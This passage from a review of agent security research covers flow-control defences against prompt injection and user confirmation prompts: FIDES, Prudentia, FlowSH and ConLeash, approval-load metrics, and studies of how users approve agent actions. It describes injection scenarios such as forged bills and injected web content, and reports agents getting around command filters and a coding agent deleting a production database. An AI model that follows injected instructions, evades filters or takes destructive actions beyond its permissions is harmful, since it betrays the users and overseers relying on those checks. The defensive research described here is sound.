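Most of the completion rates reported so far come from agents that could not ask the user to allow a blocked call. Asking lets agents complete some of the tasks that would otherwise fail, but it takes the user's time and depends on the user's judgement.

### From a refusal to a question

In the earlier banking example, the agent has read an untrusted bill and tries to pay it. When the policy check fails, the software can pause and show the user the proposed payment instead of returning an error to the planner. If she approves, the payment runs, but the next payment in the same conversation will need another approval because hers covers only that call.

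Kolluri and colleagues let ordinary software decide when to ask the user for confirmation, so an injection can't persuade the model to skip this step. An attacker may still influence what the user sees, because details in the confirmation prompt can come from the attacker's text. The paper leaves the prompt's design to future work but suggests showing the labels and where the data came from.

Asking in advance only works if the software can tell what an action will do. This is difficult for a shell, the program developers use to run other programs, because a short command can start a script that changes many files. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a shell for agents that runs the command first and keeps its file changes separate from the real files. It then checks which data the command read and which files it changed. If any change breaks the policy, the user gets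 one prompt covering all the changes, since applying only some could leave the files inconsistent. A network request can't be undone, so the shell blocks a forbidden one before it leaves, and the agent can ask for permission to retry.

Users may also care when they are asked to confirm. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming at checkpoints during a task to confirming once at the end.

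### Approval load and TCR@k

Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures. Let t₁ to tₙ be the tasks in a benchmark, and let τᵢ be the sequence of tool calls that the agent makes on task tᵢ. As before, ⟦tᵢ⟧ is the set of sequences that solve the task. Let v(τᵢ) be the number of calls in τᵢ that fail the policy check, each of which would produce a prompt. Then

```
approval load  =  Σ v(τᵢ)      (over the tasks with τᵢ ∈ ⟦tᵢ⟧)

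TCR@k  =  (1/n) · |{ i : τᵢ ∈ ⟦tᵢ⟧ and v(τᵢ) ≤ k }|
```

The approval load is the total number of prompts across the completed tasks. TCR@k is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most k prompts each. TCR@0 is therefore the share it completes without any prompts, and TCR@∞ is the ordinary completion rate when the user approves everything.

Here is a made-up set of four tasks. The ordinary agent has no labels and asks before every consequential action.

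| Task | Isolated agent | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Send Ana a summary of three emails | Completed, 0 prompts | Completed, 1 prompt |
| Pay the bill in a file | Completed, 1 prompt | Completed, 1 prompt |
| Make the three payments listed in an email | Completed, 3 prompts | Completed, 3 prompts |
| Book the hotel with the best reviews | Failed after 5 prompts | Completed, 2 prompts |

The isolated agent's approval load is 0 + 1 + 3 = 4. Its TCR@0 is 25%, its TCR@1 and TCR@2 are both 50%, and its TCR@3 is 75%. Allowing more prompts does not raise its TCR further. The ordinary agent's approval load is 7. Its TCR@0 is 0%, its TCR@1 is 50%, its TCR@2 is 75%, and its TCR@3 is 100%.

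Kolluri and colleagues object that earlier studies of isolated agents, including the original FIDES and CaMeL papers, compared TCR@0 for the isolated agent with TCR@∞ for the unprotected one. In the example, those rates are 25% and 100%, which suggests that isolation loses three tasks out of four. When both agents follow the same rule, isolation gains one task if neither may ask the user and loses one if both may ask without limit.

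### An agent that plans around the policy

In FIDES, the planner isn't given the policies, so it may open a variable unnecessarily and then need approval for every consequential call that follows. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on top of FIDES to avoid this. Prudentia keeps the same enforcement but adds each tool's policy and the conversation's current label to the planner's instructions. Before opening a variable, the planner must state why the quarantined model can't do the job and which calls it plans to make afterwards.

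Randori's planner endorses data itself, whereas Prudentia can ask the user to endorse a document. Suppose an email lists ten tasks, each needing a consequential call. If the planner opens the email without endorsement, the conversation becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, the conversation stays trusted and the ten calls run after a single prompt.

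Endorsement saves prompts only when more than one consequential call follows. Opening data without endorsement leads to one prompt per consequential call, while endorsement leads to a single prompt. The planner is therefore instructed to request endorsement only if it predicts more than one such call. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks for descriptions of her appointments and a link for resetting a password. The planner predicted no consequential calls, so it opened the data without endorsement and finished with no prompts. It has to make this prediction before reading the data, so the prediction can be wrong.

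Kolluri and colleagues considered an equivalent prompt for private data that would ask the user to approve a document for release to anyone. They left it out because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, and a prompt about a specific message better reflects that situation.

### Prompts on AgentDojo

The table compares four agents under the same policies. The agent "with labels" is the ordinary agent plus label checks, so it prompts the user for confirmation only when a tool call fails a check. The last three columns are percentages of AgentDojo's tasks, and all figures are averages over five runs.

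| Model | Agent | Approval load | TCR@0 | TCR@1 | TCR@∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 59.4 | 28.0 | 63.1 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4o | With labels | 39.4 | 38.4 | 66.6 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | 7.8 | 50.3 | 54.6 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o | Prudentia | 23.8 | 42.5 | 58.4 | 61.4 |
| o3-mini | Ordinary | 48.2 | 24.3 | 54.4 | 62.5 |
| o3-mini | With labels | 32.4 | 35.5 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| o3-mini | FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1 | 60.8 | 64.3 |
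| o3-mini | Prudentia | 16.4 | 59.1 | 66.1 | 69.8 |
| o4-mini | Ordinary | 48.6 | 32.8 | 62.9 | 70.1 |
| o4-mini | With labels | 34.6 | 42.5 | 66.0 | 70.1 |
| o4-mini | FIDES | 36.8 | 53.2 | 68.5 | 75.7 |
| o4-mini | Prudentia | 19.2 | 59.4 | 70.3 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5 | Ordinary | 52.0 | 35.1 | 63.2 | 72.3 |
| GPT-5 | With labels | 40.4 | 43.4 | 66.2 | 72.3 |
| GPT-5 | FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1 | 72.7 | 78.9 |
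| GPT-5 | Prudentia | 7.3 | 72.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

On o3-mini, label checks alone cut the confirmation load from 48.2 to 32.4 without losing any tasks, because they change only which calls lead to a prompt. FIDES cut it to 18.8 and Prudentia to 16.4. The share of tasks completed without any approval rose from 24.3% for the ordinary agent to 35.5% with label checks alone, 50.1% with FIDES and 59.1% with Prudentia.

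On o4-mini, FIDES completed 75.7% of tasks with a load of 36.8, and Prudentia completed 73.2% with a load of 19.2. With Prudentia, a user would avoid nearly half the prompts but lose two or three tasks out of 97. That loss is uncertain because Prudentia's completion rate had a standard deviation of about five points.

GPT-4o is an exception, because on that model Prudentia needed three times as many approvals as FIDES. It also completed fewer tasks than FIDES without approvals, but more once the user could answer one prompt per task. GPT-4o has no built-in reasoning, so it probably followed the longer planning instructions less well. On GPT-5, Prudentia needed less than a fifth of the approvals that FIDES needed.

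Much of that difference may come from a few tasks with long lists of actions. With FIDES on GPT-5, only 2.4% of the benchmark's tasks, or about two tasks, took more than four approvals. They accounted for about a third of all FIDES's prompts, according to a rough calculation from the published averages. A single endorsement saves the most prompts on tasks like these.

Prudentia reduces prompts partly by using more computation. On o4-mini, the average banking task took 7.9 model turns, compared with 3.4 for FIDES, and the average travel task took 12.3, compared with 8.0. On GPT-4o, the average task cost 3.9 to 6.3 cents, depending on the setting, up from 1.5 to 3.3 cents. Kolluri and colleagues did not try to optimise this. For most users, avoiding an interruption is probably worth a few extra cents.

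These prompt counts are also low in absolute terms. The ordinary agent on o3-mini completed about 61 tasks with 48.2 prompts, or 0.8 per task. AgentDojo's tasks are too short to show how many prompts a user would see over a working day.

### Which agent is the fair baseline

In the comparison that Kolluri and colleagues criticise, using o3-mini, FIDES scores 50.1% and the ordinary agent 62.5%, a loss of 12.4 points. If neither agent may ask for confirmation, FIDES is ahead by 25.8 points. If both may ask without limit, it is ahead by 1.8 points, which is within the noise. Whether isolation appears to lose tasks therefore depends on the choice of baseline.

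The paper's preferred comparison assumes that an agent without flow control must ask before every consequential action. Existing products offer some support for this assumption. GitHub Copilot lets its agent read files freely but asks before other tool calls. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 production agents in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that 15 of them ask for approval while running and none of the 21 use trust labels.

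Agents with an approval feature don't necessarily ask about every action, and many users turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of 290 reports about agents and users' files. Users who approve actions automatically already get the ordinary agent's 62.5% task completion rate without any prompts. Isolation gives them protection they lacked, but with fewer completed tasks or more prompts. Users who now approve every action themselves get fewer prompts under isolation.

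A user who reviews every action before approving it may also catch the agent misunderstanding her request or inventing a fact. A flow policy can't detect either error when all the data is trusted. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that flow control can replace only the approvals needed for security. A company that keeps prompts to catch mistakes will eliminate fewer of them than the approval load suggests.

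### Browser and shell tasks

Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which a browser agent uses copies of GitLab and Reddit that contain injections. Its 84 cases combine 21 attacker goals with two user tasks, commenting on a post and upvoting one. Prudentia shows its planner the site's own buttons and links but hides what users have written.

The ordinary agent averaged 2.9 to 3.7 approvals per task on GitLab, depending on the model, and 1.0 to 1.7 on Reddit. Prudentia needed none, and no attack diverted it. It completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent on every model, and on Reddit with o4-mini it completed 63.9% of tasks, compared with 36.1% for the ordinary agent. The injections often confused the ordinary agent but never reached Prudentia's planner.

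Zero prompts is expected, because neither user task requires reading what anyone posted. The policy also treats scrolling and opening tabs as harmless, and assumes that attackers can't change what those actions do on these two sites. WASP therefore shows that label checks remove unnecessary prompts about clicks, but it has no task that tests Prudentia's choice between endorsement and approval.

The FlowSH tests are more varied and use a recent model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Kim and colleagues wrote 17 office and research tasks and added the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work done through a shell. They compared FlowSH with three sandboxes, which use fixed lists to restrict file and network access, and with an agent that tracks labels only in its conversation. In one setting, each design requested approval from a simulated approver for every call it could not guarantee was safe. In the other,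 nobody answered, so the two label-based designs blocked such calls, while the sandboxes ran whatever their lists allowed. The table gives completion rates in percent and the average number of prompts per completed task.

| Design | Office: with approver | Office: prompts | Office: no approver | Terminal-Bench: with approver | Terminal-Bench: prompts | Terminal-Bench: no approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
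| Lax sandbox | 96.1 | 6.7 | 94.1 | 77.5 | 9.7 | 77.9 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5 | 5.7 | 76.5 | 64.4 | 10.0 | 64.8 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1 | 0.0 | 47.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Conversation labels only | 60.8 | 1.8 | 35.3 | 67.8 | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| FlowSH | 88.2 | 1.2 | 58.8 | 67.8 | 0.4 | 61.8 |

With an approver, FlowSH produced about a sixth as many confirmation prompts as the lax sandbox on office tasks and less than a twentieth as many on Terminal-Bench. Its task completion rate was 8 to 10 percentage points lower. Part of the gap on Terminal-Bench arose because FlowSH stops all programs when a command ends, which is unrelated to its policy. Of the 86 failed runs, 21 needed a server or similar program to keep running in the background.

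Without an approver, FlowSH scored 35 points lower than the lax sandbox on office tasks, but all 51 attacks on the lax sandbox succeeded. Those attacks assume the worst case, in which the attacker controls everything the model writes once the injected text reaches it, so they don't measure how often GPT-6.2 Sol would follow injected instructions.

FlowSH's prompts on office tasks all came from those that combine untrusted and private data, which needed 2.5 approvals per completed run. Without an approver, completion fell from 77.8% to 22.2% on these tasks and stayed at 100% on the others. People who seldom combine the two kinds of data might hardly notice FlowSH, but someone who compares confidential plans with web pages all day would see far more than the average of 1.2 prompts.

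### What the counts assume

No person answered any prompt in these experiments. On AgentDojo, Kolluri and colleagues ran the agents without attacks, recorded every call that failed a check and treated it as approved. FlowSH's simulated approver refused every call that the attacker's text had influenced and approved the rest, but a real user has no way of knowing which calls were influenced.

Attacks could add prompts that the AgentDojo counts don't include. When Kim and colleagues tested this, FlowSH produced an average of 1.2 prompts before the approver stopped an attack, compared with 4.1 for the lax sandbox. In 39 of 45 attacked runs, FlowSH's first prompt was about the attack.

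Leaving out failed tasks has a larger effect. Kolluri and colleagues argue that a user would stop approving once the agent was getting nowhere, and they found that most failed runs kept repeating calls that the policy rejected. But the user would still have to answer several of those prompts before giving up. In the made-up example, the isolated agent's load is 4, but its user would have seen 9 prompts. Failing the tasks that need approval also lowers an agent's load, as happens with the strict sandbox, so the load has to be read together with TCR@∞.

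The assumption that users judge every prompt correctly matters most for security. The AgentDojo tests count no successful attacks because the user is assumed to refuse every harmful call, and FlowSH's results with an approver rest on the same assumption. But participants in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) approved 55.0% of unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt. Kim and colleagues say that nobody has verified whether FlowSH's more detailed prompts lead to better decisions.

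### Permission for a range of actions

An endorsement covers one document, whereas ConLeash, the permission system of Li and colleagues, lets one answer from the user cover a range of future actions. Many agents already offer an "Always Allow" button, but it usually applies to a whole tool. A user who clicks it when the agent emails a brochure to a customer also permits every later email, whatever the recipient or attachment.

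ConLeash describes each call by four properties:

- where the data comes from, ranging from one exact file through its folder to the whole computer
- where the data goes, such as the agent's conversation, the internal network or the internet
- whether the data is sensitive
- what the call does, which can be reading, writing, deleting or running a program

A permission has the same four parts, and a new call runs without a prompt if it falls within an existing permission on all four. For example, if the user has allowed the agent to read ordinary files in `/project/sales/`, it can read another price list there without asking. Reading a password file in the same folder triggers a new prompt because the data is sensitive, and deleting the price list triggers one because the permission covers only reading. Each prompt offers several ranges, such as this file only or everything in the folder,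 and ConLeash stores the user's choice as a rule. If several rules apply, ConLeash follows the most specific one, and if equally specific rules disagree, it prompts the user.

Users can also state prohibitions in plain language, such as never sending files outside `/project/` to external recipients. A model translates the sentence into a formal rule, which no later approval can override. ConLeash tracks sensitive data through intermediate steps, so the prohibition still applies if an agent compresses a secret file before emailing it.

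ConLeash's labels record whether data is secret but not whether an outsider wrote it, and ConLeash does not isolate the planner. An injected instruction that stays within a permission therefore runs without a confirmation prompt. If the user has allowed the agent to email project files to anyone at a client company, an attacker there could make the agent send the wrong project file. FIDES would check whether untrusted text had influenced the decision to send.

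### ConLeash's benchmark and user study

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of tool calls, totaling 3,538 steps. A language model generated the sequences from the descriptions of 13 real tool servers, and the researchers reviewed them. In most sequences, the agent gets a permission and later makes a call that exceeds it. ConLeash made the right decision at 98.2% of steps. It let 98.3% of permitted calls through without asking and caught 99.4% of calls that exceeded the permission. It got every step right in 82.6% of the sequences that used several servers.

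Li and colleagues derived the correct answers by simulating ConLeash's own rules, so these figures are weak evidence of whether users would agree with the decisions. The score mainly measures how reliably a model translates tool calls into the four properties. That translation takes 4.69 seconds per call, and the 8.2 milliseconds mentioned earlier cover only the rule check that follows. Li and colleagues expect caching to remove most of the delay.

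The researchers also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, with 1,435 tool calls. They labelled 291 calls as exceeding earlier permissions, again using ConLeash's definition, and ConLeash caught 278 of them. Permissions for whole tools caught none. Claude Code's Auto mode, in which a model judges whether a call is risky, caught six, but it is meant to stop dangerous commands, not to track what the user has agreed to.

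The user study had 16 participants, recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn. Each completed three tasks with ConLeash and three with a conventional interface, while a researcher moderated over a video call. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with the conventional interface. ConLeash let 41.9% of tool calls run without a prompt because an earlier answer covered them. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference.

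With so few people, 15 out of 16 is compatible with a true preference rate of about 70%. Nine of the participants used AI agents at least daily, so they may differ from the general public, and the researcher's presence could have encouraged favourable answers. The preference is still clear enough to take seriously as an early result. The study is weaker evidence that ConLeash reduces prompts over time, because each session lasted about an hour and Li and colleagues don't report a comparable share of automatic calls for the conventional interface.

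A larger study of standing rules found a smaller benefit. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions. One group approved each action. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something, and then saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. But five of the 18 actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically, so each participant's rules removed only about two prompts. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules did not reliably save time once setup was included.

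### When a broad approval is a mistake

Wrongly endorsing a to-do list can harm a user more than wrongly approving a single payment, because the agent then carries out every item on the list, including any that an attacker added.

Even so, endorsement is not always more dangerous than separate prompts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has added three harmful items to the list and that the user misses 20% of the harmful requests she sees. An average of 0.6 harmful actions run whether she judges each item in a separate prompt, with independent mistakes, or endorses the whole email once, with the same 20% chance of missing the problem. The chance that at least one harmful action runs is 49% with separate prompts and 20% with endorsement, so an attacker who needs only one success would do better against separate prompts. The chance that all three run is 0.8% with separate prompts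 and 20% with endorsement.

The 20% may differ between the two cases. A harmful item could be harder to spot in a long email than in a prompt that shows one payment and its recipient, but a user who has just approved nine harmless items may not look closely at the tenth. Kolluri and colleagues did not test either possibility with users.

Standing permissions are riskier in one respect, because the user grants them before there is any harmful action to notice. In Yan's study, participants chose "allow" for only 10 of the 140 rules, but those rules allowed 15 actions that went beyond the user's request. The 16 "never" rules stopped 31 such actions but also blocked 11 that the task required. The damage can be much larger in real deployments. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to a configuration that gave the agent write access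 to live systems during development work.

ConLeash limits this damage by keeping permissions narrow and letting prohibitions override them. In the user study, it correctly enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions participants wrote. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague to translate. ConLeash can't yet express a permission that expires at the end of the day, or a ban on inviting people from outside the company to calendar events.

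The harm from a mistaken permission also depends on how long the permission lasts. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports that most of the five commercial agents it examined let users change or revoke permissions, but few of the 21 research systems do. Users who can revoke a permission still have to remember granting it. Wang and colleagues found that permissions in production agents tend to widen with each "Always Allow", and that none of the agents has a systematic way to narrow them.

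## What users do with confirmation prompts in practice

When an isolated agent asks the user whether to allow blocked calls, its safety depends on the user's answers. None of the production agents that Wang and colleagues examined use trust labels, so field data on confirmation prompts come from agents that ask for other reasons. Most of these are coding agents, which write software on a developer's computer and ask before they run a command or change a file.

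### Approval rates in Claude Code

The most detailed figures concern Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of the agent's permission prompts. By August the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users were much less likely to approve Claude Code's plans for whole tasks, and rejected 39% of them.

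Anthropic has a commercial interest in these figures. Both posts promote auto mode, which has a model review actions instead of the user, and the case for it is stronger if manual review works badly. Anthropic also advertises that the agent can work for hours without interruption in auto mode, which presumably means more paid use. But in March Anthropic conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. Neither post gives the number of users or prompts behind the percentages.

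### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Anthropic reads the 97% as a sign that many users click through by reflex, while granting that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Safe commands could explain the figure without any reflex. Let b be the share of requests that a careful user should refuse, c the share of those bad requests that the user does refuse, and f the share of good requests that she refuses. Then

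```
approval rate  =  1 − b·c − (1 − b)·f
```

If 3% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 97%. Much worse reviewers can have the same approval rate, as these invented cases show.

| Reviewer | Bad requests (b) | Bad requests refused (c) | Good requests refused (f) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 3% | 100% | 0% | 97% |
| Misses most bad requests | 10% | 30% | 0% | 97% |
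| Refuses at random | any share | 3% | 3% | 97% |

Nobody has published the true share of bad requests. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Claude judged only 0.8% of those actions irreversible. This doesn't measure the share of bad requests, because users may want an irreversible action and a reversible one can still be a mistake. But it makes a share below 3% plausible, in which case even a perfect reviewer would approve more than 97% of requests.

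The rejected plans show that users don't accept whatever the program proposes. They are weaker evidence that users neglect the other prompts. A plan covers a whole task and can fall short of what the user wants in many ways, so far more than 3% of plans may deserve rejection. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for a better one.

Between March and August the share of refused prompts fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have grown used to approving prompts, or newer models may propose fewer bad commands, which would give even careful users less to refuse. In an interview with Willison in July 2026, a member of the Claude Code team recalled that when the product first came out, she read every prompt extremely carefully and often refused. She delegated more with each new model.

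Several kinds of evidence would help to separate careful approval from reflex:

- Independent graders could judge a random sample of requests without knowing what the user decided. Even an estimate of b alone would help. Users refuse only 3% of prompts, so if graders found 10% of requests to be bad, users could have caught at most 30% of them.
- Decision times would show whether users spend longer on long or risky commands. Someone who approves a forty-line script within a second has not read it.
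- Refusals of similar requests could be compared between the start and the end of a long session. A drop would point to fatigue, since better models can't explain a change within one session.
- Researchers can plant a request that they know to be dangerous, as Anthropic did in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

In one published result that resembles such grading, Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action as serious as deleting rows from a production database without the user's explicit request. Manual approval therefore lets some serious harm through. But flagged sessions are not a random sample, and the figure leaves out the harmful requests that users refused, so it doesn't show what share of harmful requests users miss.

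### Users who stop the prompts

Many users turn off some or all confirmation prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. Of all users, 62% have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

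Many users make these permissions very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so permission to run Python is in effect permission to delete files or send them to another computer. It is unclear from the post whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote a permission. The share of all users who have effectively exempted the shell from review is nearly half in the first case and about a quarter in the second.

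Users may not realise how much they have allowed. After the ConLeash study, Li and colleagues told their 16 participants about four situations in which an earlier "Always Allow" click permitted something harmful. In each case most participants had not expected it, and their median concern rating was the highest on the scale.

Switching prompts off can be reasonable, for example when a developer runs the agent on a machine with nothing valuable on it. Users may also supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the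 work and stepping in when necessary.

This is a reasonable account of how developers correct ordinary mistakes, but it offers little evidence about security. They most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because it was slow or doing too much (17%). None of the five most common reasons was to stop a dangerous action. An injected command can also send away a password file in a single call, before anyone watching can react. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start, which weakens the comparison.

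### What developers say they read

Researchers can ask users directly how carefully they read prompts, but the answers depend on users knowing and admitting how they behave. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners in 2026 and then surveyed others, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Among those respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default (they could choose several answers). A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time.

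In the interviews, one developer found it exhausting to check every request, another said there were too many to go through, and a third complained of having to click something every ten seconds when the agent was supposed to save time. A developer with three hours to deliver some work stopped reading altogether and only tested the result.

ConLeash's participants reported reading prompts less carefully. Only 3 of the 16 said they read prompts carefully and decide each time, and 13 said they use "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. Both numbers are less stark given the wording of the questions, which Li and colleagues published. One alternative to careful reading was "It depends on the situation", which can describe a sensible user. The question about "Always Allow" offered "never", "sometimes", "often" and "always", so the 13 probably include people who do this only occasionally.

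In the largest of these surveys, reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 64% of 203 developers said they often approve at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not clearly more careful with prompts. Among them, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for an unread prompt, because a command can leak a secret without leaving any trace in the finished code.

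Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how much they hear about problems and how much they approve. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than the rest for six of the seven kinds of action.

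All these survey answers are self-reports from volunteers. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 70.1% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. Users probably pay less attention than they report.

In the same survey, however, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they did not expect. Someone who skims routine commands but checks deletions carefully could approve 97% of prompts and still catch most of the bad ones, but only if the bad ones look dangerous.

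### Public reports of lost and leaked files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected 290 public reports, mostly GitHub issues, from February 2024 to March 2026. They concern coding agents that had damaged or leaked files or could have done so. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its output.

User approval played a part in 105 reports. These include the 80 cases of automatic approval mentioned earlier and 31 in which the prompt gave too little information to judge the request, so at least six reports involved both. Reading a prompt of the second kind carefully may not help much. A prompt for `python3 setup.py`, for instance, looks like a routine installation step, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. In another case, the agent asked to run a dense one-line script, and the prompt showed the script but not the files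 it would change.

These reports can't show how often prompts fail, because users who refuse a bad command have no reason to write about it and there is no count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong. The researchers also had no category for rubber-stamping, where a user approves a command without reading a clear warning. The reports do show that tired users are only part of the problem, since failures in the agents' own safeguards, such as command filters that an agent could get around, contributed to 218 of the 290.

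### Whether reviewers of agent-written code grow more lenient

Confirmation prompts leave no public record, but code review on GitHub does. When a coding agent finishes a change to a public project, it submits a pull request, and a person approves it, asks for changes or leaves comments. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten such requests between January and July 2025.

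These reviewers approved 27.9% of the time in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. The increase was smaller between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Just over half of the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

Yu and colleagues checked several other explanations:

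- Approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the date. The two increase together for any one reviewer, though, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, so the data can't separate them well.
- The typical pull request did not get smaller, so later ones were probably not much easier to review.
- In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Reviewers were therefore not becoming more lenient in general.
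- Among people who reviewed several agents' work, approval of Codex, Copilot and Devin rose by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 points. This makes it less likely that one agent's improvement explains the rise, but the samples were small.

These checks don't rule out the possibility that agents in general were writing better code. All four agents in the study received updates during 2025. Better agent code would raise approval of agents' work but not of people's, which fits the data. Yu and colleagues see the drop in comments as a sign of less inspection, but better code would also attract fewer comments.

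A follow-up on the same reviews somewhat weakens the case for habituation. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, found no decline in how varied, specific or constructive the remaining comments were, and they describe the rise in approval as small. They suggest that the cleanest test would be to count defects found after a project accepts the code, but the dataset doesn't record them.

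Code review also differs from permission prompts. Even in the last tenth, reviewers approved less than half the time. They had hours to decide and wrote for a public audience, whereas a prompt stops the developer's own work until she answers.

### Older studies of phone permissions and browser warnings

The same problem appeared on phones. Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions at installation, and users had to accept all of them or not install the app. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during a given installation. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered three questions about what permissions meant. But a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a specific time they had cancelled an installation because of permissions.

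Later versions of Android let users decide on each permission separately. Cao (2020) followed 1,780 people in ten countries for 30 days, using an app that recorded which permissions they granted or denied and asked them questions during everyday use. The study also measured which permissions people expected apps to request and how those expectations affected their decisions. A similar study of coding agents would help explain the 97% by comparing what users approved with what they thought they were approving.

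Research on browser warnings suggests that attention depends partly on design. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites a large 2013 field study by Akhawe and Felt as evidence that the presentation of a warning changes how people respond, and other work showing that people pay less attention when a warning keeps reappearing. ConLeash's participants granted lasting permissions far more often when they could limit them to a folder or a recipient, though this doesn't necessarily mean they read the prompts more closely.

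What a prompt displays may also affect how closely people review it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of code changes) were less likely to approve four risky kinds of action without close review. Diffs may help by giving people something concrete to check, or careful people may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to read prompts. Survey data can't establish which explanation is right.

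### Prompts about blocked flows

Nearly all the recent evidence is about developers whose agents ask them to approve one action after another. An isolated agent asks only when a flow policy blocks a call, which can happen far less often. Prudentia on GPT-5, for example, needed 7.3 approvals across all the AgentDojo tasks it completed. If people stop reading prompts because there are too many, they will probably read a larger share of the prompts from an isolated agent.

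Harmful requests could still be rare among the prompts an isolated agent shows its user. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of an agent's 1,000 actions is harmful. If the agent asks about every action, 0.1% of its prompts are harmful. If it is isolated and asks about only 50 actions, including the harmful one, the share is 2%. A perfect reviewer would then approve 49 of the 50 prompts. A user who approved all 50 without reading them would be wrong only once, so experience would give her little reason to start reading.

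The prompts may also look less suspicious than those of a coding agent. Developers say they read more closely when a request is unexpected. In the banking example, the user has asked the agent to pay a bill, so she expects a prompt about a payment. If someone has forged the bill, the only visible sign may be an account number she doesn't know by heart.

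## Whether reviewers catch a dangerous request

Researchers can measure how many dangerous requests users miss by planting such requests and counting how many people refuse them. They can't learn this from products' approval rates.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic published a large experiment of this kind in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

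Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the time. After 50 or more prompts they refused about 5% of the time, not much more often than Claude Code's users refuse prompts of any kind.

The drop looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not say that it assigned session lengths at random, so testers who had answered 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic also does not report how many testers the 5% is based on.

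Fatigue within a session can't explain most of the approvals. If every tester had done as well as those early in a session, about 179 would have refused and about 870 would still have approved. The testers may, however, have brought habits from other work.

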